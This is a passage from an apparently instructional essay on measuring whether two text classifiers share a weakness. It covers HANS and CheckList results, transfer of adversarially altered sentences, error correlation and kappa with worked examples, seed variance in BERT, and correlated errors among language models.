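On the test of numerical reasoning, ESIM also caught up after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs dropped. A classifier seems unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. About 35% of the hypothesis sentences contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled neutral. Three rules based on patterns like this were enough to score above 80%.

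When retraining quickly fixes a failure, the classifier may have learned only a quirk of the test. For example, the classifier that Naik and colleagues retrained learned to ignore a single phrase.

McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiment is more informative because the classifiers differ in what they can represent. They added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the MNLI training data. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, with no loss on MNLI, but DA scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. DA ignores word order, so it represents "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" identically, and more training data cannot change this.

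They also left some constructions out of the new training data to see whether the repair would extend to them. BERT got every swap right without training on the swap template, which is good evidence that it had learned something about word order. But when the added data contained only passives that were not entailed, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, answering "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

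Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, derived competing predictions from the two causes. If BERT already represents grammar but hasn't connected it to entailment, a few training examples of one construction should help with others too. If it lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of each construction.

The extra examples came from swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". BERT got all the HANS swaps right with 405 of these examples, about 0.1% of the training data, and 53% right with 101. The largest set, of 1,215, also raised accuracy on prepositional phrases from 41% to 89%, although none of its examples were designed to teach them. Pairs with randomly shuffled words didn't help. So for most constructions,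 the problem was the training data.

Passives were again the exception, at 13% even with the largest set. Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training may not have prepared BERT well enough to handle them. McCoy and colleagues' BERT did classify passives correctly after retraining on far more examples, but the experiment with the missing passives makes it doubtful that the model had learned how they work.

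Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, show how much the choice of follow-up items matters. They trained BERT on pairs such as "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years". When the training and test items used the same mix of numbers, BERT seemed to have learned the task after about 10,000 examples. But when they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had probably memorised how the numbers in its training data ranked by size.

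For the plane hypothesis, a tester could retrain the classifier on 100 sentences ending in "but it wasn't" and then test it on endings like "No such night came." If it classified those correctly, that would suggest the original failures came from missing training data. If it didn't, the cause would be less clear, because the classifier might be unable to recognise reversals or might need training examples that word them in more than one way.

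## How to measure a weakness shared by two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers label 1,000 new sentences modelled on the one about the plane, and all the gold labels are right. The first classifier gets 400 wrong and the second gets 300 wrong. Saying that they share a weakness could mean three different things, and these totals aren't enough to establish any of them.

### Same items, same kind of item, same reason

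| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Both fail on the same items | Both classifiers' results for every item, with more shared failures than their separate failure rates would produce |
| Both fail on the same kind of item | Failure rates on test items and matched controls, with a clear gap for each classifier |
| Both fail for the same reason | Edits or controls that separate the suspected feature from its rivals, with the same pattern of answers from both classifiers |

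The first two claims can be true when the third is false. A classifier that relies on the word "awful" and one that treats "wasn't" as negative both get the plane sentence and its close variants wrong. Telling them apart requires a control sentence without a strongly negative word.

Conversely, programs can share a fault but rarely fail on the same tests. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran one million random tests in 1984 on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

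Their main statistical test counted the test cases on which at least two programs failed, regardless of cause. There were 1,255, about ten times as many as the programs' individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same statistical test to programs written by AI agents and found 429 such cases, compared with 115 expected under independence. These counts are strong evidence that programs fail on the same test cases, but they can't show that two programs failed for the same reason.

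A failure hypothesis is a claim about a kind of item, so the first step is usually to test whether both classifiers fail on that kind. Whether they fail for the same reason matters more to someone who hopes that one repair will work for both.

### Transfer rate and joint failure

The transfer rate is the second classifier's failure rate on fresh items written from a weakness found in the first. "Fresh" means nobody used the items to form the hypothesis or selected them by looking at either classifier's answers. In the example, the transfer rate is 30%.

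As with a single classifier, that figure means little without matched controls. If the second classifier fails on only 5% of the controls, the weakness has probably transferred.

Joint failure is the share of all items that both classifiers get wrong. Suppose it is 24%:

| | Second wrong | Second right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| First right | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

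The second classifier fails on 240 of the 400 items that the first one fails on, or 60%. The transfer rate is only 30%, because it also includes the 600 items that the first classifier gets right, and the second fails on just 10% of those. The difference between 60% and 10% is evidence that the failures overlap.

### The correlation between errors

If the failures were independent, both classifiers would fail on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split joint failure into this part and a part that comes from correlated errors:

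joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, and the square roots are the standard deviations of each classifier's errors, with a wrong answer counted as 1 and a right answer as 0. The correlation between the errors is ρ. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to pairs of models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any two events that either happen or don't. Rearranging it for the example gives

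ρ = (0.24 − 0.12) / (0.490 × 0.458) ≈ 0.53

The two failure rates also limit how much overlap is possible:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint failure ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two classifiers fail on 400 and 300 of the same 1,000 items, they can share at most 300 failures, so the joint failure rate can't exceed 30%. It can be as low as zero, because the two sets of failures can fit into 1,000 items without overlapping. If the two failure rates added up to more than 100%, some overlap would be unavoidable.

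The correlation in this example could be at most 0.80. Because the maximum can be below 1, Gorbett and colleagues also report the correlation as a share of its maximum, which here is 0.53 / 0.80, or about 67%. Another fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why this is useful. It made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program failed every test that the second failed. The overlap was as large as possible, but the correlation is only about 0.40.

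*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a real case close to the upper limit. Two AI agents running the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks, and both failed on 36.3%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 14.6%, and the maximum possible was 37.2%. The effect also appeared in set-ups where neither agent saw the other's output, so one agent passing its mistakes to the other can't be the whole explanation.

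A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean much less joint failure. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on five datasets, including IMDB and a small entailment dataset called RTE. Much of the study used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. About half of the joint failure came from the p₁p₂ term, which depends on accuracy alone. It therefore makes sense to report each classifier's failure rate and the joint failure rate alongside any correlation.

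### How certain the correlation is

Error consistency is a similar measure, which researchers often use to compare image classifiers with people. It is Cohen's kappa, calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong instead of on the labels themselves. In the example, the classifiers are both right or both wrong on 78% of items, and independence predicts 54%, so

kappa = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.52

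*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two classifiers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.5 is what you would get if the second copied the first one's result on half the items and got the rest right or wrong independently. When their accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. If only one of them makes errors, kappa is zero, however many it makes.

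Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to find the margin of error for kappa. A program draws 1,000 items at random from a set of 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, that range was about 0.2 wide at 400 items. A tester with 200 sentences therefore can't say much about whether one pair of classifiers has more overlap than another. If the sentences come from templates, the program should draw whole templates rather than single sentences, for the same reason that failure rates need clustered standard errors.

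### Why the comparison set matters

Suppose a test has 400 suspect items, which have the feature named in the failure hypothesis, and 400 control items. Each classifier fails on 90% of the suspect items and 5% of the controls, and within each group the two classifiers fail independently.

| Items | Both wrong | Only first wrong | Only second wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 suspect | 324 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
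| 400 control | 1 | 19 | 19 | 361 |
| All 800 | 325 | 55 | 55 | 365 |

The correlation is zero among the suspect items, because 324 out of 400 is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. It is also zero among the controls. But over all 800 items, each classifier has a failure rate of 47.5% and the joint failure is 40.6%, so

ρ = (0.406 − 0.226) / 0.249 ≈ 0.72

Both results are correct. The 0.72 arises entirely because the two classifiers do badly on the same kind of item. The zeros mean that once you know a sentence's group, knowing the first classifier's result doesn't help you predict the second's.

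Each classifier fails on 90% of sentences with the feature and 5% of sentences without it, which is a clear shared weakness. A tester who looked only at the sentences with the feature might still report that the classifiers' errors are unrelated. The correlation within that group can't reveal much, because when each classifier fails on 90% of the sentences, both must fail together on between 80% and 90% of them.

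The pooled correlation also depends on the mix of items. If only a tenth of the items were suspect, the correlation would drop from 0.72 to 0.56 with no change in either classifier. The separate failure rates for suspect and control items don't depend on the mix, so they are easier to compare across studies.

A high pooled correlation doesn't show that the suspected feature is responsible, either. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain why independently written programs can still fail together. They define an input's difficulty as the share of all such programs that would fail on it. Failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult, and the variance in difficulty measures how far the failures are from independence.

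Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. The suspect and control items work the same way, but their probabilities are much further apart, at 0.90 and 0.05 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

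*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this argument to AI models that write software and models that check it. If both kinds of model tend to do worse as inputs get harder, the covariance between their failures can't be negative, so some positive correlation is likely on almost any mixed set of sentences. For example, two sentiment classifiers may both make more errors on long reviews, rare words or sarcasm. If the suspect items in a set are longer than the controls, the pooled correlation will be high even if the failure hypothesis is false.

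The controls therefore need to be about as hard as the suspect items in every other respect. The correlation between the two classifiers' errors within the suspect group is also worth checking. If it is clearly positive, some gold labels may be wrong, or the hypothesis may be too broad. On HANS, for example, BERT did much worse on swaps and passives than on conjunctions. If a second classifier showed the same pattern, the two classifiers' errors would be correlated across all the overlap items, and a narrower hypothesis would fit both.

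### A partial check without gold labels

Gorbett and colleagues have a way to prove, without gold labels, that two models share an error. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "this review is positive" and "this review is negative", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false.

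In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. These contradictions prove 6 shared errors, but the other 4 shared errors look the same as correct agreement. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check detected 30% to 45% of the shared errors in their answers on IMDB and RTE.

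The check suits prompted models that judge each claim separately. A fine-tuned encoder outputs only one label, so it can't contradict itself in this way. The guarantee also fails if neither claim is true, as with the plane sentence when the writer's final opinion is neutral.

### Whether the wrong answers match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) take the multiple-choice questions that two models both get wrong and measure how often the models choose the same wrong answer. They prefer this to overall agreement because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

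If two models each picked a wrong answer at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time on the question set with three wrong options per question, and 12.7% of the time on the set with up to ten options per question. Almost every pair of models that Kim and colleagues tested agreed more often than this.

This measure is useless for sentiment with two labels. A positive sentence has only one wrong label, so two classifiers that both get it wrong always agree, even if one relies on "awful" and the other on "wasn't". The measure is also useless for the judge and lawyer pair when the scoring accepts both "neutral" and "contradiction", because "entailment" is then the only possible error.

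With three entailment labels and one gold label, the measure is informative because two classifiers can be wrong in different ways. If the gold label is neutral, one may answer "entailment" and the other "contradiction". The 50% agreement expected from random guessing between those two labels is rarely a fair baseline, because some wrong answers are more attractive than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that two models' wrong answers can coincide up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. They therefore estimate the baseline from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

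With only two classifiers, a rougher baseline can still be calculated. Suppose both get the same 100 neutral pairs wrong, and the first answers "entailment" to 90 of them and the second to 80. If their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the pairs. An observed agreement of 76% is therefore close to what their separate tendencies to answer "entailment" would produce, even though it is well above 50%.

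Those habits may still be the most interesting result. A word-overlap hypothesis predicts that classifiers will wrongly answer "entailment", and both do. Counting how many of each classifier's errors go in the predicted direction is probably a more useful test of a failure hypothesis than counting how often the two agree. A count like this cast doubt on Naik and colleagues' negation hypothesis.

Tieman and Markou also separate failing together from giving the same answer. Among the cases where at least one model is wrong, they calculate the share where both give the same wrong answer. This equals the share where both are wrong, multiplied by the share of those joint errors where the answers match. In the example with 1,000 items, at least one classifier is wrong on 460 and both are wrong on 240, or 52% of the 460. If the task had three labels and the wrong answers matched three quarters of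 the time, the product would be 39%. The product alone doesn't show which factor made it high or low, and differences in difficulty between questions raise the share where both are wrong.

### Filtered items and testing in both directions

If a tester filters the items to keep only those that the first classifier gets wrong, that classifier's failure rate, p₁, is 1, and the joint failure rate equals the second classifier's failure rate. The correlation is undefined because the first classifier's results no longer vary.

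The comparison also becomes lopsided. These are the same 1,000 items as before:

| Items kept | First classifier fails | Second classifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| The 400 that the first gets wrong | 100% | 60% |
| The 300 that the second gets wrong | 80% | 100% |

The classifier used to filter the items looks worse. Someone who saw only the 400 items might conclude that the second classifier is far more robust, and someone who saw only the 300 might conclude the reverse.

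Phang and colleagues saw this effect in Adversarial NLI. The workers who wrote its second and third rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI did about as well as guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa did markedly worse. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a dataset's difficulty with the model used to create it.

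Keeping every valid item, whatever either classifier answers, removes this bias. One imbalance remains, because the hypothesis came from a failure of the first classifier, and the second may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. The tester can deal with this by starting again from a failure of the second classifier, writing a new hypothesis and new items, and running both classifiers on those too. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

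| Where the weakness turned up | First classifier: test / control | Second classifier: test / control |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 40% / 8% | 30% / 6% |
| Second classifier | 12% / 9% | 45% / 7% |

The first classifier's weakness transfers to the second, which shows a gap of 24 points between test and control items. The second classifier's weakness hardly affects the first, where the gap is 3 points and could easily be chance. A tester who started only from the first classifier's failures would have thought the two were much alike.

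## How often weaknesses carry over, and why

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same CheckList items through five sentiment classifiers. Three were commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2, where they scored 92.7% and 94.8%. All five are out of date, so the failure rates below don't describe current classifiers, but they show the kinds of pattern such a comparison can produce.

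| Type of sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise or criticism: "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "Not" beside a bad word: "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end: the plane sentence | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Neutral: "The company is Australian." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
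| Neutral with "not": "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| Question answered "Yes" | 9.0% | 57.6% | 20.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Question answered "No": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

Four of the five classifiers got most of the plane sentences wrong, though they seldom misclassified straightforward praise or criticism. BERT also did fairly well when "not" was next to the negative word, so its problem was probably with reversals late in the sentence rather than with negation in general. The cause of the Google service's errors is less clear, because it also got more than half of the simple negations wrong.

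RoBERTa learned sentiment from the same SST-2 labels as BERT but failed on only 7.2% of the plane sentences. Unless the difference came from chance in training, those labels can't be the whole cause of BERT's failures. RoBERTa also failed on 30.2% of the sentences with distant negation, like the one about the pilot and the Tuesday, compared with 74.0% for BERT and at least 98.4% for the commercial services.

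The neutral sentences were a problem mainly for BERT and RoBERTa. SST-2 has no neutral label, so these two models could pass only by giving neither positive nor negative a high probability. A tester who compared only these two would correctly report that the weakness transfers, but it comes from the missing label and has little to do with language.

The commercial services did much worse on neutral statements when "not" was added. "This aircraft is not private" expresses no negative sentiment, so the services may have been treating "not" itself as a sign of it. This is a guess, because the published rates don't show which wrong answer each service gave. It is also the main rival explanation for the plane sentence.

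BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same failure rate on questions answered "No", about 55%. A classifier that relied only on the adjective would fail on nearly all of these. One that labeled every sentence containing "No" as negative would get "fantastic? No." right and "bad? No." wrong, so it would fail on about half if the set contains as much praise as criticism. The second pattern fits the observed rate better, but confirming it would require the models' individual answers.

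Ribeiro and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same data to detect duplicate questions, and the two models again had different weaknesses. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 91.1% and 91.3%. But when one question asked about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other asked about their life after, BERT failed on all the pairs and RoBERTa on none.

### Sentences altered to fool one classifier

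CheckList starts from a general description of a behaviour. Much other research on transfer starts from a single text, changes words until one classifier gets it wrong, and then tries the altered text on another classifier. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Is BERT Really Robust?* with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. WordCNN, WordLSTM, InferSent and ESIM are older neural networks.

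| Dataset | Altered to fool | Failure rates of the other two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 15.1%, BERT 9.8% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 25.1%, BERT 12.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 15.9%, WordLSTM 14.9% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 37.3%, BERT 32.3% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 50.6%, BERT 40.7% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 41.8%, ESIM 45.4% |

These rates need to be compared with how often the three classifiers failed on unaltered IMDB reviews, which was 9% to 11% of the time. BERT failed on 9.8% of the reviews altered to fool WordCNN and 9.1% of unaltered reviews, so there may have been almost no transfer. The fair baseline is probably a bit lower, because TextFooler alters texts that its target had classified correctly, and those tend to be easy for other classifiers too.

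Transfer on SNLI looks much stronger, since the ordinary failure rates there were only 11% to 16%. Some of it may come from edits that changed the correct label. When people labelled 100 SNLI pairs before and after TextFooler altered them to fool BERT, the labels matched in only 85% of cases. For example, Jin and colleagues note that changing "kid" to "girl" in a hypothesis sentence can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

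In their results, texts altered to fool WordLSTM transferred better on average than those altered to fool BERT on IMDB, and texts altered to fool ESIM transferred slightly better than BERT's on SNLI. These results don't support their conclusion that texts altered to fool BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues looked for short phrases that lower a classifier's accuracy when placed in front of any text. They tested whether phrases that worked against one model also worked against another, using BERT and an LSTM, both trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

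| Phrases found with | Tested on | Accuracy lost, positive texts | Accuracy lost, negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.9 points | 51.2 points |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.3 points | 25.3 points |

Which direction works better depends on the label. Phrases also carried over between LSTMs trained on the Treebank and those trained on IMDB, with losses of 18 to 34 points. Song and colleagues kept sentiment words out of the phrases, but one phrase used on positive texts mentions an accident. A review that opens with an accident sounds less cheerful, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable.

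### General rules compared with single sentences

In a much larger comparison, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested 63 classifiers on film reviews and news topics. News texts altered to fool LSTMs also fooled the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) 19.0% of the time, while those altered to fool the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time.

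This asymmetry arises partly because some classifiers are easier to fool. To allow for that, Yuan and colleagues trained each classifier twice with different random starting weights and used as a baseline how often texts that fooled one copy also fooled the other. In their invented example, the baseline is 90% for classifier A and 60% for classifier B, and texts that fool a third classifier fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. The third classifier's weaknesses are closer to B's, because B's rate is only 10 points below its baseline, while A's is 20 points below.

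The failure rate of a retrained copy of the first classifier is a useful baseline for any transfer test. If the copy fails on only 60% of the items, there is no reason to expect a different classifier to fail on all of them.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for replacement rules that work on any text. Each rule consists of a correct label, a word and a synonym to replace it with. For example, a rule might change "excellent" to "splendid" in a negative review. They derived the rules from a group of six classifiers and allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in a text.

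| Classifiers | News topics fooled | Film reviews fooled |
|---|---|---|
| All 63, on average | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| LSTM | 75.9% | 95.3% |
| BERT | 33.0% | 58.3% |

The process was repeated on SNLI with three classifiers that had not been used to find the rules. The rules fooled these classifiers 68.4% to 73.8% of the time. TextFooler, which can check each classifier's answers while it searches, did about as well, at 67.7% to 75.8%.

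A replacement rule is like a failure hypothesis in that anyone can apply it to new sentences, so it's encouraging that the rules carried over so well. But the rates aren't directly comparable with those for single altered sentences, because a rule can change several words in each new text, whereas the other studies reuse a fixed sentence and count whether it works again. Some rules may also change the correct label. One changes "average" to "mediocre" in a positive review and another changes "brilliant" to "brainy", so after a few such edits, a less favourable answer may be fair.

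### The same BERT trained 100 times

Fine-tuning involves chance, but the comparisons so far mostly treat "BERT" as one classifier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS items where complete word overlap is misleading, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

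| HANS construction, not entailed | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A tester who compared the lowest and highest runs would probably conclude that they were quite different classifiers. The BERT in the original HANS study, which scored 0% on swaps, was a single sample from this range.

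The spread also shows how many training runs a comparison needs. On swaps, the standard deviation across runs was 17 points. If the second classifier varies as much as the first, and the tester trains each one n times, the 95% margin for the difference between their average scores is roughly

1.96 × 17 × √(2/n)

The margin is 47 points with one run each, 21 points with five and 11 points with twenty. Writing more test sentences doesn't reduce it. The margin matters only for conclusions about a type of classifier. Someone choosing between two finished classifiers can test only those two.

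Passives differ from swaps because every run failed on them. Two BERT runs that both fail on "The senators were helped by the managers" share a weakness that this pretrained model and training data produce almost every time, whereas two runs that both fail on swaps may do so partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between BERT and RoBERTa in the UNMASK study, because RoBERTa's 80.5% on misleading overlap is far above the best of these 100 runs.

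On ordinary MNLI items, the runs were much more alike. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of those 526 arguably have wrong gold labels. In one item labeled entailment, the premise says that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis sentence adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report.

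Later work suggests that the better and worse runs learned distinct solutions. Training is often compared to walking downhill in a landscape where height stands for error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that did relatively well on misleading overlap and those that failed badly lie in separate basins of this landscape. Both basins have about equally low error on MNLI, so you can't tell from a run's MNLI score which basin it is in.

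In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on the SST-2 sentiment dataset with ten random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training). They ran 18 CheckList tests on each resulting model and left one that performed unusually poorly out of the main analysis. The remaining nine had similar failure rates on most tests, but they often failed on different sentences.

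| Test | Agreement on which items fail (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
| Negated praise | 0.03 |
| Negated praise with neutral words in between | 0.11 |
| Opinion that changes over time | 0.25 |
| Feelings that suit or don't suit a film genre | 0.58 |

Runs can share a weakness even when agreement within one kind of sentence is low, as the suspect and control items in the previous section showed. But with low agreement, one run's failure on a single sentence poorly predicts what another run will get wrong.

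The genre test has the highest agreement, but its labels are the easiest to dispute. All the runs misclassified sentences that describe a horror film as terrifying, which the test labels as praise, and sentences that describe a drama as funny instead of serious, which it labels as criticism. The second label can be disputed because plenty of people like a funny drama.

### Newer models on HANS and negation

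The results above come from BERT-era classifiers. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested five prompted language models on HANS, a negation test called NAN, and the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. The standard prompt contained eight solved SNLI examples.

| Model | HANS | Negation | Stress tests | HANS, prompt with explanations |
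|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 76.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 75.4% | 84.3% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0% | 74.2% | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 74.7% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 81.7% |

The BERT model in the original HANS study averaged about 55% over the whole set, little better than answering "entailment" every time. The newer models clearly did better. But half of HANS consists of controls where "entailment" is correct, and these scores combine both halves. A model that scores 88% could be equally accurate on both halves, or it could get every control right and fail on 24% of the other items. Only separate failure rates for the two halves would show whether the newer models still favor "entailment".

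Four of the models scored within two points of one another on negation. The similarity could come from a shared weakness, disputed labels or coincidence, and telling which requires item-by-item results.

The last column shows how much the prompt affects the results. For each of the eight examples, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of why each of the three labels might apply, and the prompt instructed the model to write similar explanations before choosing a label. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's HANS score by 12 points without any change to the model, but lowered its SNLI accuracy from 87.2% to 84.0%. When the second classifier is prompted, it therefore consists of both the model and its prompt, so changing the prompt between test items would invalidate the comparison.

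Small edits have also lost much of their effect. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried an older editing method on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and it fooled them in about 1% of cases or fewer.

The models Honda and Oka tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is close to the best available at the end of 2026, so their scores can't show what current models get wrong. A high HANS score from a current model would also be weak evidence that it lacks these weaknesses, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the model's training text. New sentences written from the same failure hypotheses would be a better test.

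### Language models that share wrong answers

Broader studies of language models show which pairs of models tend to make the same mistakes. These studies use multiple-choice questions and other tasks with definite answers, so they are only indirect evidence about sentiment and entailment. The existing results for entailment, including the overlapping errors of Kohli's nine judge models, agree with them.

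Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the leaderboard with 71 models and 42% on the one with 349, where most questions have more options.

They then estimated how much different factors add to this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, it was 6.6 points higher if the same company had made both models and 7.6 points higher if both had the same base architecture. On the smaller one, a shared company added only 2.2 points and accuracy mattered more. According to their regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, that rises to

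60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7%

where the last term is an extra amount for pairs in which both are accurate.

Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different. It may also be that, as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are on questions whose reference answers are wrong or disputed. Checking the shared errors by hand would show how much of the effect this explains.

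Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on the smaller leaderboard, and chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A tester who picked them as the first and second classifiers would see near-perfect transfer but learn almost nothing about how widespread the weakness was.

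In September 2026, Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict shared errors from how models write. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. The distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If they shared more phrasing, the joint file would be smaller and the distance lower. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance due only to the answers' lengths and the characters they contained.

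Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten question sets, after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was weak, at −0.22 (95% range −0.31 to −0.12), and it shrank to −0.11 when a different model was used to measure similarity of meaning.

Choosing models that wrote differently had a small practical benefit. Majority votes from groups of five such models were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. A tester could use the same measure of difference to choose a second classifier unlike the first, without looking at either one's failures.

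### Rival causes of a shared failure

When two classifiers both fail on new items written from one failure hypothesis but do well on the controls, there are at least five possible causes besides luck in training. Each would produce a different result when the tester changes one part of the set-up.

| Cause | Prediction | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | The failure follows the labelled data, whatever the base model | Keep the base models and change the labelled data |
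| Shared pretraining | The failure follows the pretrained model, whatever the labelled data | Keep the labelled data and change the pretraining |
| Architecture | The failure persists with new data and new seeds | Train different designs on the same data, with the same way of splitting text |
| Ambiguous items | Nearly all good classifiers "fail", and people disagree too | Collect blind human labels, then drop the disputed items |
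| The generator's style | The failure disappears when another writer uses the same hypothesis | Have several generators and people write matched test and control items |

**Training data.** Yuan and colleagues have some of the best evidence that classifiers share weaknesses because of their training data. Besides the rules from their six classifiers, they made a second set without using any classifier, by counting which words go with which label in the training data. On film reviews, these word-count rules fooled the 63 classifiers 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the rules from the six classifiers. On news topics the gap was wider, 39.6% against 69.0%. So much of what the film-review classifiers had in common was visible in their training data, subject to the doubts about labels mentioned above.

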